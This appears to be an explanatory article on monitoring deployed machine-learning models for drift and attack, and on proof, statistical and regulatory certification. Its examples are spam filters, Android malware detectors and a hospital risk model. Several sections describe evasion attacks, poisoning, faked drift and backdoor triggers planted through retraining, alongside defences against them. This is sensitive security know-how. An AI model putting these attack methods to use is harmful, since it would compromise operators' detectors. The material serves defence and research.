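# Detecting when machine-learning models deteriorate under attack or drift, and replacing them with certified models

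## How deployed models deteriorate, and three meanings of "certified"

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it on data they have collected, measure its error on examples they held back, and then deploy it, or put it to work on new data. The measured error predicts the later error only while the new data resemble the old. Model deterioration is a rise in a deployed model's error, or in its error under attack, on the data it now receives. An operator who notices it can repair the model, fall back on a simpler system or a person, or replace the model. An operator who replaces it needs some reason to think the new model is safe, and engineers often give the reason that it is "certified". The word can refer to three quite different things: a mathematical proof, a statistical bound or an official approval.

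Most of the ways a deployed model deteriorates can be seen in a spam filter, which labels each email spam or legitimate. Mail changes with the seasons and with recipients' jobs, recipients change their minds about what they want to read, and spammers rework their messages until some get through. Spam filters were also early subjects of research on attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks, traces work on evading them to 2004 and on corrupting their training data to 2008.

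### Drift and forgetting

Drift is a change over time in the data a deployed model receives, whether or not it harms the model. In the notation used here, X is the input (the email), Y is the right label, and P denotes their probabilities. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) describes two restricted kinds of drift. In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X), the right answer for a given input, stays the same. For example, a firm opens an office in Lisbon and a third of its mail is now in Portuguese, but the right label for an invoice hasn't changed. In label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same, as when a campaign doubles the share of spam but spam messages look the same as before. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, recipients begin to report as spam a weekly newsletter they used to read,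 so the same text now has a different right label.

Real drift usually mixes several kinds of change. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's example of medical diagnosis, a flu season changes how common a disease is while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms, so neither restricted description holds. Drift also differs in pace. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes sudden drift, incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states, and gradual drift, in which old and new data alternate and the old data become rarer. Some drift recurs, as with Christmas advertising, and an operator who has kept last December's model can then reuse it.

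Catastrophic forgetting comes instead from changes to the model, and can happen even when the world stays the same. It can occur during continual learning, which means training a model further on new data after its first training, often during deployment. Each round adjusts the same weights that carried the earlier skills, and unless the developer takes precautions, nothing in the training preserves those skills. An email filter trained further on a month of fake bank notices may get better at catching them but start letting through the pharmacy advertisements it used to block. A monitor that only compares incoming mail with older mail will miss this.

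### Attacks, and why average accuracy does not measure them

Evasion means changing an input so that the deployed model gets it wrong. The classic example is the good-word attack, which Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek described in 2005. Many simple spam filters add up a weight for each word in a message, positive for words typical of spam and negative for words typical of ordinary mail, and block the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer keeps the sales pitch and appends ordinary words until the total drops below the threshold. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) reports that a relatively small number of well-chosen words is enough. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (Hotoğlu, Sen and Can, 2025) reports that the attack in the original work got about half of the blocked spam past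 the filters.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and training data, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. Spammers are mostly black-box attackers, but they can still evade detection with simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 evasive pages among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images on these pages.

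Poisoning means planting training data that makes the trained model worse or gives it a hidden flaw. For example, a spammer fills messages with words from legitimate business mail, and the user marks them as spam. The next round of training turns those words into evidence of spam, and the filter starts to block real business mail. The older spam literature uses the term loosely. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) puts both this attack and the good-word trick under "Bayesian poisoning", though only this attack changes the training data. Poisoning can make a filter worse overall or make it fail on a few chosen messages. It can also install a backdoor, a pattern that the attacker plants in the training mail and later adds to any message they want the filter to let through.

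According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Lowd and Meek suspected that regular retraining was the only effective defense against good-word attacks on spam filters. Retraining on recent mail is also the standard response to drift, but it gives attackers a way to poison the model. Korycki and Krawczyk consider attackers who inject false data that imitate concept drift. The operator then either adapts the model to a change that never happened or adapts late to a real one. The drift detectors in use when they wrote could not distinguish false drift from real drift.

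Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model withstands attack. Ordinary error is the chance that the model mislabels an ordinary email. Error under attack is the chance that at least one change the attacker could make to such an email would cause the model to mislabel it. Ordinary test samples rarely include these altered emails, so they cannot be used to measure the gap between the two error rates.

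Hotoğlu and colleagues trained six neural-network spam filters on a public collection of mail from the energy company Enron. On 6,744 unaltered test messages, the filters were between 97% and 99% accurate. The researchers then scored words by how strongly one of the filters associated each with spam, used the scores to select 3% of the corpus, and replaced those words with a placeholder for an unknown word. That filter's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 55.4%, and it put 6,500 of the 6,744 messages in the same class. Accuracy on clean mail did not predict how much accuracy a filter would lose. The most accurate of the six dropped from 99.1% to 76.3%, while the least accurate dropped from 97.2% to 85.6%.

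How far accuracy falls depends as much on the attack as on the filter. When the experimenters replaced the chosen words with synonyms, the filter that had fallen to 55.4% stayed at 96.3%. They also altered legitimate messages along with spam, which a spammer cannot do to other people's mail, so the 55.4% is better read as evidence that the filter is fragile than as a prediction of its accuracy in use. A figure for accuracy under attack is meaningful only if the report of it states which changes the attacker may make.

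### Drift without deterioration, and deterioration without visible drift

A change in a model's inputs does not always mean that the model has deteriorated. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this with a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They fed it distorted images and tested whether its error rose by 10 percentage points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags across them plainly changed the inputs but did not consistently raise the error by that much. Shifting the digits sideways did, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest of the distortions.

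Drift can even reduce a model's error. Suppose a filter mislabels 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. When spam makes up 30% of the mail, the overall error is 3.8%; if label shift raises spam to 70%, the error falls to 2.2%. An alarm triggered by the changed mix would correctly detect drift, but the filter would not have deteriorated. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, found harmless shifts in data on incomes and hospital readmissions, and concludes that a difference in distribution is not equivalent to harm to predictions. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) points out that older detectors raise false alarms on such data.

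The inputs may also change because of a fault in the software that prepares the data, even when the population has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separates these two causes and notes that either can produce the same observed shift. If a mail-server update strips the subject lines before messages reach the filter, the operator should repair the server, because retraining the filter on mail without subject lines would make the fault permanent.

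Concept drift, the opposite case, is worse because the inputs can look exactly as before while the right answers change. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) gives the example of a city-centre flat whose price fell during the COVID-19 pandemic although the flat was the same. A pricing model given the same floor area and address would still return the previous year's price. Detecting such a change requires labels, meaning the right answers for recent cases. Without them, operators can estimate the loss of accuracy only by making assumptions about how the world is changing. Operators often lack labels because labelling costs money and requires human judgement, and because labels for future events do not exist yet.

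### False alarms and detection delay

Every monitor needs a rule for how much evidence is enough to raise an alarm. A false alarm is one raised when the model has not deteriorated. It leads to an investigation and perhaps an unnecessary retraining, and it makes the operator less willing to believe the next alarm. Detection delay is the time, or the number of cases, between the start of deterioration and the alarm. For a given method and a given flow of data, requiring more evidence reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

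A two-sample test compares a reference sample, such as last spring's mail, with a recent one. It reduces the difference to one number and estimates the probability of getting a number at least that large if both samples came from the same source. If that probability is below a chosen level, commonly 5%, the operator declares drift. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical feature, such as message length, using the largest gap between the two samples' cumulative curves. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses a kernel statistic to test many features at once. The deployed model turns each input into a list of numbers, which is then transformed mathematically, and the statistic is the squared distance between the averages of the transformed lists in the recent and reference windows. On unlabelled mail, both tests can detect drift but cannot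 show whether it does harm.

A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart works on a stream, and suits small, lasting changes that no single day's figure would reveal. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives the rule for an upward change:

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + x_i − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_i > h.

Here x_i is the latest measurement, μ₀ its normal average, k an allowance for ordinary fluctuation and h the threshold. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four standard deviations for h. Suppose staff check about 1,200 messages a day, and the filter's daily error averages 2% with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Then k is 0.2 points and h is 1.6 points. If the error rises to 2.5%, a typical day adds 0.3 points to the sum, and the alarm comes on about the sixth day. Doubling h would make false alarms much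 rarer but delay this alarm to about the eleventh day. A rise to 2.1% is smaller than the allowance, so the sum would tend to fall back to zero and the chart might take very long to raise an alarm.

Testing a model repeatedly raises the chance of a false alarm. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm on any one day has a 64% chance of at least one over twenty independent days. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard confidence bound kept to its stated error rate when checked once but soon exceeded it when checked continuously. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), naive repeated testing also gave many false alarms, while schemes based on CUSUM stayed close to the intended 5% on models whose accuracy was constant. Sequential tests, including some that treat evidence as a bettor's winnings, allow checking at any time without pushing the false-alarm rate above its stated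 limit.

### Three meanings of "certified"

A proof certificate is a mathematical proof that a model satisfies a specification, a precisely stated property, for every input in a stated set. For example, a very short proof can rule out the good-word attack on a filter that adds up word weights. If training forbids negative weights, no added word can lower a message's total, so a blocked message stays blocked whatever the spammer appends. No finite amount of testing could establish this, because there are infinitely many possible messages and additions. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* builds on this idea.

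The proof covers only the property in its specification. The spammer can still misspell or delete the incriminating words. Nor does the proof guarantee accuracy, since a filter that blocks all mail satisfies the same property. For neural networks in general, the proof requires specialised software, and Vassilev and colleagues list its limits as poor scaling to large networks, heavy computation and a restricted set of supported operations. Randomized smoothing, which relies on a model's most likely answer under random noise, works on larger models. Drift can make the property irrelevant even though the proof remains valid, and retraining can produce a new model to which the proof no longer applies.

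A statistical certificate is a bound on a model's error that holds with a stated probability, computed from sampled data. The simplest comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Draw n cases at random, label them, and count the model's mistakes. The chance that the true error exceeds the observed error by ε or more is at most exp(−2nε²). Set that chance equal to δ, the risk of being wrong that one will accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ,

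true error ≤ observed error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose the filter mislabels 5% of the sampled mail and δ is 0.05. With 100 labels, the added margin is 12.2 percentage points, so the certified upper bound on the true error is about 17%. With 1,000 labels, the margin is 3.9 points and the bound is about 9%. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 labels, because halving the margin requires four times as many labels. Raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the bound with 1,000 labels only from about 9% to about 10%. Hoeffding's bound is also looser than necessary when the model's losses vary little, and Podkopaev and Ramdas prefer bounds that take the variance into account.

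The formula assumes that the cases are an independent random sample of the mail in question, that n was fixed beforehand, and that the same cases were not used to train or choose the model. Messages that users happen to report are not a random sample. Lamaakal and colleagues, who compute a related bound on a moving window of recent cases, call uniform random sampling the key condition. Even a valid bound covers only the mail from which the sample came. It limits the average error rate, so the filter can still fail constantly for some group of users. It also gives no guarantee against new kinds of spam.

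Regulatory certification is approval by an authority that a model, or a plan for changing it, meets legal requirements. Many medical devices need this approval, but spam filters generally do not. It determines who may sell or use the model and for what purpose. Depending on the law and the product, the supporting evidence may include proofs, statistical bounds, clinical trials or none of these. Approval does not by itself imply a particular error rate. As the data change, a model approved at 5% error can drift to 15% and remain approved until someone measures the difference and acts on it.

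## Malware detectors whose targets adapt

A malware detector classifies programs as malicious or harmless, using patterns it learned from labeled programs. Malware authors can often check in advance whether their programs will get past it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, point out that an attacker can query a classifier like any other customer. The programs a detector blocks therefore influence which programs it receives later.

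Adversarial drift is drift that someone causes to make a model fail. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, it changes only the malicious samples and depends on which model the operator has deployed. In their simulated attack, the attacker starts from one sample, tries variations at growing distances from it, and keeps those that the classifier accepts as legitimate. The attacker then blends the accepted samples and adds small changes to produce many more. A different classifier would have accepted different variations, so the drift would have gone in a different direction.

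*LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) attributes changes in malware to Android updates and changes in developers' habits as well as deliberate evasion. Its example of evasion is SoumniBot, a trojan that obscures the file in which an Android app declares its permissions and components. An operator who finds malware that the detector missed often can't tell which of these was the cause.

Malware researchers call nearly all of these changes concept drift. A detector classifies a program from a list of its features, not from the whole program. If an attacker gives a malicious program the same features as a harmless one, the correct label for each program stays the same, but the correct label for that list of features changes, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

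### How fast detectors decay

A test that mixes programs from different years at random is too easy because the detector has trained on malware newer than some of the test programs, which it could not do in real use. TESSERACT, a study that Feargus Pendlebury and colleagues presented in 2019, helped to establish testing in time order. It covered 12,735 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2016, with about nine harmless apps for each malicious one. The ratio matters because too much malware in a test set makes a detector's warnings look more reliable than they are.

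Haque and colleagues extended this kind of test to more than a decade. They collected 1,008,381 Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and about 37% of them were malicious. The labels came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. An app counted as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if at least four did, and they discarded the apps in between. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the last month of each year for testing, and never updated the detectors. The detectors used only static features, such as requested permissions and calls to system functions, which software can read from an app's files without running the app.

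The table gives the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and did about as well as any of the four detectors. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged apps that are malicious and the share of malicious apps that the detector flags.

| Apps tested | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% | 97.7% |
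| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% | 85.8% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% | 83.9% |

The detector got worse only at catching malware. It wrongly flagged fewer harmless apps than before, so an operator who judged it by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving. It missed nearly two thirds of the malware, but its accuracy stayed near 84% because most of the later apps were harmless.

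The decay was also uneven, so a detector's age is a poor guide to its current error. The unchanged detector's F1 fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher in 2019–2022 than in 2018, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. Haque and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on 2012 apps from an older collection called API Graph. That detector missed about a quarter of the malware from 2013 and nearly half from 2014, but its performance then levelled off through 2018.

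In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether other kinds of features last longer. They kept 858,859 apps for which they could extract static features, a record of what the app did when it ran in an isolated environment, and a graph of which functions call which. The behavioural features did worse than the static ones, even though one might expect an app's behaviour to be harder to disguise than its files. LightGBM's F1 on static features fell from 91.6% on apps from the training period to 40.3% after a shorter gap and 35.7% after a longer one. On behavioural features it fell from 85.2% to 34.7% and then 25.3%, and on call graphs from 91.5% to 32.6% and then 29.8%.

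Combining the features helped most after the longer gap, when LightGBM reached 47.9%. That figure is probably optimistic, because Kamol and colleagues report the best combination for each detector and test period, and an operator would have to choose one in advance. After the shorter gap, even the best combination did slightly worse than static features alone.

These experiments measure ageing more than attack. Nobody had deployed the test detectors, so no malware author could have probed them, although many authors were presumably trying to evade commercial antivirus products. A detector that attackers probe could decay faster. The tests also miss some failures, because they count a sample as malware only if at least four antivirus engines recognise it.

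### Setting aside programs unlike the training data

An operator who can't replace a detector on a fixed schedule needs a warning when it deteriorates, preferably before new programs are labeled. One approach is to have the detector leave programs unclassified if they differ too much from its training data, and pass them to an analyst. Transcend, which Roberto Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, applied this idea to malware, and its 2022 successor Transcendent developed it further.

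Haque and colleagues tried a version that measures distance, based on an earlier system called CADE. A neural network learns to turn each training app into a short list of numbers, so that apps of the same class end up close together and apps of different classes far apart. The operator then computes the centre of each class, the usual distance of its members from that centre, and how much those distances typically vary. The network converts each new app in the same way. If the app's distance from the nearest centre exceeds the usual distance by more than 3.5 times the typical variation, the operator sets it aside. For example, if the distances in a class are usually 2.0 units and typically vary by 0.4, the limit is 3.4 units.

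The researchers trained this system on apps from 2013 and tested it on apps from 2014 to 2024, using the ten malware families that appeared in every year of their collection up to 2024. The apps that the system set aside were clearly farther from the centres than the rest. This is true almost by definition, because the system used distance to choose which apps to set aside, so it does not show that the detector was wrong about those apps or right about the others.

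The distances may also be uninformative. In *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Yudin, Reddy and colleagues applied CADE to Android apps from 2015 and 2016. Some large malware families formed distinct clusters, but many small ones had no clear structure, and unfamiliar apps were scattered through most of the space, so no distance limit could reliably identify them. A malware author who copies the features of harmless apps has a further advantage, because the copy will lie close to the harmless centre.

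A monitor could instead track which features most influence the detector's verdicts. Haque and colleagues compared the 100 most influential features from one month to the next and found that the two lists usually had fewer than 20 in common. The overlap was nearly always low, even in years when the detector performed well, so a drop in it would be a poor warning sign. They also used only 100 test apps a month, so some of the change may be sampling noise.

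### A hidden classifier that disagrees

Sethi and Kantardzic built on their earlier method, margin density, which tracks the share of incoming samples that fall in a classifier's margin, the strip of uncertainty on either side of the boundary between two classes. This requires no labels. For a classifier without a natural margin, the operator trains several models on different subsets of the features and counts the samples on which they strongly disagree. In earlier experiments, the method performed about as well as one that used labels for every sample. It raised fewer false alarms than a method that monitored only the features, because changes far from the boundary did not affect it.

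An attacker can exploit this by finding samples that the deployed model accepts with confidence, because those samples never enter the strip. To address this, Sethi and Kantardzic propose Predict-Detect, in which the operator divides the features between two classifiers. The deployed classifier gives the verdicts that customers and attackers receive, while the operator keeps the hidden classifier's output secret. Attackers who probe the system learn only which features affect the deployed classifier. When they change those features, the deployed classifier starts to accept their programs, but the hidden one may still classify them as malicious. More frequent disagreement between the classifiers indicates drift, and the operator can then request labels for a small number of samples and retrain.

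Suppose the deployed classifier uses an app's permissions and the hidden one uses its calls to system functions. A malware author discovers that the detector blocks apps that request permission to send text messages, and rewrites the malware to work without that permission. The deployed classifier now passes the app, but the hidden one still flags it because the app's other function calls resemble those of known malware. The operator can also use such disagreements to decide where to look for attacks, which is useful when malware is rare and a random sample would be mostly harmless.

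The scheme's classifier uses only some of the features, which may make it easier to evade. Sethi and Kantardzic accept this risk because they think it would be worse for an attacker to learn so much about the training data that the malicious samples match legitimate ones on every feature. Retraining on the same features can't fix that, so the operator has to find new ones by hand.

In experiments, the scheme detected adversarial drift that conventional methods with partial labels missed, and it needed labels for less than 6% of the data on average. However, the attacks were simulated on real security datasets, with attackers who learned from the deployed classifier. A malware author who hides a small malicious component inside a complete copy of a popular app changes both sets of features at once, and both classifiers may accept the result.

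### Drift that an attacker fakes

An operator should adapt the model to genuine drift but not to poisoned data that imitates drift, which Korycki and Krawczyk study. Many drift detectors are vulnerable to such data because they work in two stages. When the detector issues a warning, the operator starts storing recent examples and training a new classifier on them in the background. If the evidence of drift grows stronger, the new classifier replaces the old one. An attacker who can trigger the warning and then supply many of the stored examples can shape the replacement. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish attacks that corrupt individual examples from attacks that inject an entire false concept, a consistent set of examples that looks like a new pattern in the data.

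Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. When the data changes, the network rebuilds recent examples less accurately, and this increase in error signals drift. An ordinary network of this kind would also learn from corrupted examples. To reduce their influence, Korycki and Krawczyk modified the training procedure and the energy function, which scores how well the network's internal state fits an example.

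The detector limits how far suspicious examples can move it, without checking where they came from. This should work best when false examples are a scattered minority, since a large, consistent set looks much more like a genuine change. Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on fully and sparsely labeled streams, and devised a measure of how much a detector's performance suffers as more drift is injected. They report high robustness. However, Yudin and colleagues note that the method is aimed at attacks that cause the wrong adaptation, not at backdoors, which can leave a model's ordinary performance intact.

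### What retraining needs and what it restores

The main burden of regular retraining is labeling samples. A large service like VirusTotal processes about 1.8 million samples a day, according to Kamol and colleagues, so even Sethi and Kantardzic's figure of less than 6% could mean labeling up to 108,000 a day. Analysts can't examine that many by hand, so researchers commonly rely on the votes of antivirus engines for labels.

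Requiring more engines to agree makes malware labels more reliable but leaves fewer malware samples. Haque and colleagues required four engines to agree before they called an app malicious. Raising the requirement to ten would have removed 58% of the malware from their collection. Programs that only one to three engines flag are also hard to use for retraining, because they may be harmless apps flagged by mistake or new malware that most engines do not yet recognise, which is the most important kind for the detector to learn.

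Retraining restores more accuracy the more closely next month's malware resembles the malware in the new training set. Results on apps from the training period give a rough upper limit, which was an F1 of about 97% for Haque and colleagues and about 92% for Kamol and colleagues. Yudin and colleagues' Android detectors were over 99% accurate on held-back apps that resembled the training data, but they did not do significantly better than random guessing on malware from rare families excluded from training.

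Much malware is new or rare. More than 150,000 of the roughly 370,000 malicious apps in Haque and colleagues' collection belonged to no named family. If a similar share of next month's malware is unlike anything in the training set, even a detector retrained promptly with correct labels will miss some of it. A retrained detector may also miss some malware that its predecessor caught, even if it does better overall.

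### Backdoors planted through retraining

Yudin and colleagues study attackers who plant a backdoor through the programs that an operator collects for retraining. The attacker adds a trigger, a particular combination of feature values, to harmless programs that the operator then collects. The operator correctly labels these programs harmless, so checking for wrong labels doesn't reveal the attack. The model learns to associate the trigger with harmless programs, so it lets through malware that carries the trigger.

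To choose triggers, the researchers used an existing attack that estimates how much each feature contributes to the model's classifications. One version gives the most influential features values that are rare in the data, another gives them common values, and a third builds the trigger step by step so that a working program can contain it.

The researchers tested the attack on two kinds of detector. The first was an intrusion detector, which classifies network traffic as normal or as commands to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They put a 100-byte trigger in 5% of the harmless training traffic, trained twelve models, and kept the eight in which the attack worked more than 75% of the time. In those eight, it succeeded 77% to 86% of the time, and accuracy on clean traffic was between 97% and 99.5%. The second was an Android malware detector trained on data from a collection of 152,188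 apps. With a trigger of 30 features in 2% of the training data, the attack succeeded 59% to 73% of the time, and accuracy on clean apps stayed above 98%. An operator who checked only ordinary accuracy before releasing either detector would not have noticed the attack.

The proposed defence adds noise to each incoming sample and measures how much the model's score changes. The idea is that noise damages the trigger, so a malicious program that depended on it starts to look malicious again. For network traffic, the procedure replaces a number m of influential features with values from a random malicious training sample, repeats this 100 times, and averages the model's raw score for "malicious". The change is then

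change(m) = 100 × |average score with m features replaced − original score| / |original score|.

With 100 features replaced, the score changed by about 225% for samples with the trigger. It changed by about 150% for Gmail traffic, which the researchers had left out of training to represent drift, and by 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. An operator could then keep the Gmail traffic for retraining and discard the samples with triggers. When the researchers left out traffic from Tinba, a botnet, samples with triggers still stood out, but the Tinba samples looked the same as familiar traffic. On Android, the score again changed most for samples with triggers, followed by unfamiliar malware.

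Methods built for only one of the two problems did worse. DUBIOUS, an earlier backdoor detector by two of the same researchers, caught 96% of the network samples with triggers, but its overall error was 32%, mostly because it rejected harmless traffic. On the unfamiliar Gmail traffic, its error rose to 72%. CADE, a drift detector, could not separate unfamiliar Android apps from poisoned ones.

Yudin and colleagues call their results preliminary. The limit that best separated poisoned from clean traffic was a change of about 140% to 160%, close to the average for the new Gmail traffic, so a filter with that limit might discard much of the new data that retraining needs. The formula also divides by the original score, so a sample whose score starts near zero can show a large change for that reason alone. None of the attacks was designed to evade the noise test. The models already contained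 the backdoor when the tests began, and the researchers did not run repeated rounds of filtering and retraining. The experiments therefore show that noise can expose a trigger, but not that a detector would stay clean over months of updates.

### What the NCSC advises for models that learn in operation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to treat a retrained model as a new one. Under its *Machine learning principles*, continual learning includes any case in which data collected during operation affect a model's behaviour, so regular retraining of a malware detector counts. The agency sees security benefits in continual learning because a model that keeps changing is harder to target. It also warns that untrusted people may be able to influence the model and that retraining can make it forget correct behaviour. The first version of the guidance, *Principles for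 the security of machine learning* (2022), adds that an attacker could deliberately cause such forgetting. It cites Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from unmonitored conversations with users, as a precedent for malicious training data.

Operators should ask who can contribute training examples and how far to trust them, filter the incoming data, and review the filters as attackers learn to bypass them. They should also record which data each version of the model was trained on, so that staff can trace an error or an attack to its source. Before release, the updated model should meet set performance targets, and it may need tests as rigorous as those for the original. The NCSC suggests running the old and new versions in parallel, in isolation or with a small group of users, and asking a person to check any update that differs greatly from the previous one. This can be demanding, because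 a system may produce new versions several times a day, each needing a new security assessment, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Releases New AI Security Guidance*.

Passing these checks does not certify a detector in any of the three senses, and the NCSC says its principles are not a framework for grading systems. A statistical certificate based on last month's programs would not cover next month's, which attackers may have written in response to the new model. Researchers have developed certificates against poisoning for models that learn online, but the malware detectors in these studies had no such certificates.

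The NCSC also tells operators to keep the ability to roll back if they discover they have trained on poisoned or mislabelled data. For a malware detector, rollback removes the poisoning only if the earlier version predates the attack. It also restores a model that was not trained on the newest malware and that attackers may already know how to evade, so the operator still needs clean, recent data to train the next replacement.

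## A hospital risk model whose outcomes arrive late or never

Hospitals use risk models to identify patients who need closer attention. One such model might read the records of people admitted to a general internal medicine ward and predict who will die within 14 days, a task from one of the experiments in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*. Suppose the ward admits ten patients a day and the model was wrong about 10% of patients in tests before deployment.

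The hospital needs patients' outcomes to check whether the error is still 10%. It learns of a death on the ward the same day but can confirm survival only after 14 days. If staff scored each prediction as soon as they knew its outcome, the early results would all be deaths, so they have to wait until everyone admitted on a given day has reached day 14. The hospital never learns some outcomes because it loses touch with patients after they go home. Outcomes can also be misleading, because staff who act on a warning may prevent a death that the model correctly predicted, and the prediction then counts as an error.

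### Checking the error after every outcome

The sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas compares two bounds. Before deployment, the hospital uses held-back patients with known outcomes to compute an upper bound on the model's original error, for example with Hoeffding's inequality. It then computes a lower bound on the error since deployment and updates it with each new outcome. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a tolerance chosen in advance.

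The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds (one for each number of cases) that all hold at once with a stated probability. The hospital can therefore check the result after every patient. If the average error since deployment never exceeds the original error by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ. Podkopaev and Ramdas typically split δ equally between the two bounds.

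This certificate is statistical and limits only false alarms. It does not guarantee a prompt alarm when the model gets worse. The test requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed minimum and maximum, but it requires no assumption about how the patients or their outcomes change.

The test can miss a substantial deterioration because of its two margins. Suppose the hospital tested the model on 2,000 patients, found 10% error, and chose δ = 0.05 and a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality adds about 3 points to the original error, so the alarm sounds only when the lower bound on the current error exceeds 18%. If the true error rises to 17% and stays there, the alarm will probably never sound, however many patients the hospital checks. A larger test sample or a tighter bound would reduce the 3-point margin.

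The test also tracks the average error since deployment, which responds slowly after a long good period. If the model is wrong about 10% of the first 1,000 patients and 20% of those who follow, the average takes another 1,000 patients to reach 15%. To avoid this delay, the hospital can start a new test with every patient and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. This procedure no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, but controls the average time until one.

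Counting wrong predictions can be misleading when deaths are rare. If 5% of patients die, a model that predicts survival for everyone is wrong only 5% of the time. The hospital could instead monitor the Brier score, which for each patient is the squared difference between the predicted probability of death and the outcome (1 if the patient died, 0 if not). If the model gave a 30% risk to a patient who died, the score is (1 − 0.3)², or 0.49. The test works the same way on these scores.

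### Betting against the model

A simpler test treats monitoring as a series of bets that the model's error is too high. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and, after each patient, multiplies it by

1 + λ(L − τ).

L is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right, τ is the allowed error rate, and λ is the size of the bet. The bettor keeps λ between 0 and 1/τ so that the stake cannot become negative. The alarm sounds when the stake reaches 1/α times its starting value. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (Cao, 2026) builds monitors from this factor.

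If the chance of an error on each patient is at most τ, the factor averages at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever grows 1/α-fold is then at most α. With α = 0.05, a false alarm occurs only if the stake grows 20-fold, and the chance of that is at most 5% however long the hospital keeps checking.

Suppose the hospital allows 10% error and the true error has risen to 20%. The best constant bet is λ = (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.90), or about 1.11. Each wrong prediction then doubles the stake, and each correct one cuts it by about 11%. The logarithm of the stake grows by an average of 0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln 0.889 per patient, or about 0.044. The alarm sounds when the stake has grown 20-fold, and since ln 20 is about 3.0, this takes roughly 67 patients. The table gives the same calculation for other error rates.

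| True error | A wrong prediction multiplies the stake by | A correct prediction multiplies it by | Patients needed, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.2 | 0.978 | 1,400 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 0.944 | 245 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.889 | 67 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 0.778 | 20 |

On a ward with ten admissions a day, 67 patients take a week to arrive and another two weeks to reach day 14, so the alarm comes about three weeks after the error rises to 20%. If the error rises only to 12%, the delay is about five months. These are typical delays, and actual ones vary by chance.

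The figures also assume that the bettor knew the new error rate and chose λ to match it. If the bettor prepares for 20% and the true error is 12%, the stake tends to shrink and the alarm may never sound. Preparing for 12% when the true error is 20% delays the alarm to about 162 patients, instead of 67. Cao's remedy is to divide the stake among several values of λ and base the alarm on their total. With eight equal shares, the best share has to grow at most 160-fold to raise the alarm, even if the other seven lose everything. At 20% error, that takes about 114 patients.

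The stake also shrinks during a long safe period. With λ = 1.11 and an error of exactly 10%, it typically falls below 3% of its starting value after 100 patients, and it must recover that loss before it can trigger an alarm. Cao therefore uses a version that resets the stake to 1 before the next bet whenever it falls below 1, much as a CUSUM chart returns to zero.

The top-ups weaken the guarantee. The chance of a false alarm within the first m patients is now at most m/A, where A is the stake that triggers the alarm. To keep that chance at or below 5% over 10,000 patients, the hospital needs A = 200,000 instead of 20. Detecting a rise to 20% then takes about 275 patients.

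### A few outcomes and many guesses

All these figures assume that the hospital learns every patient's outcome. If staff can follow up only a few patients, another model can predict the other patients' outcomes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines such predictions with a few true outcomes and feeds the result into Podkopaev and Ramdas's test.

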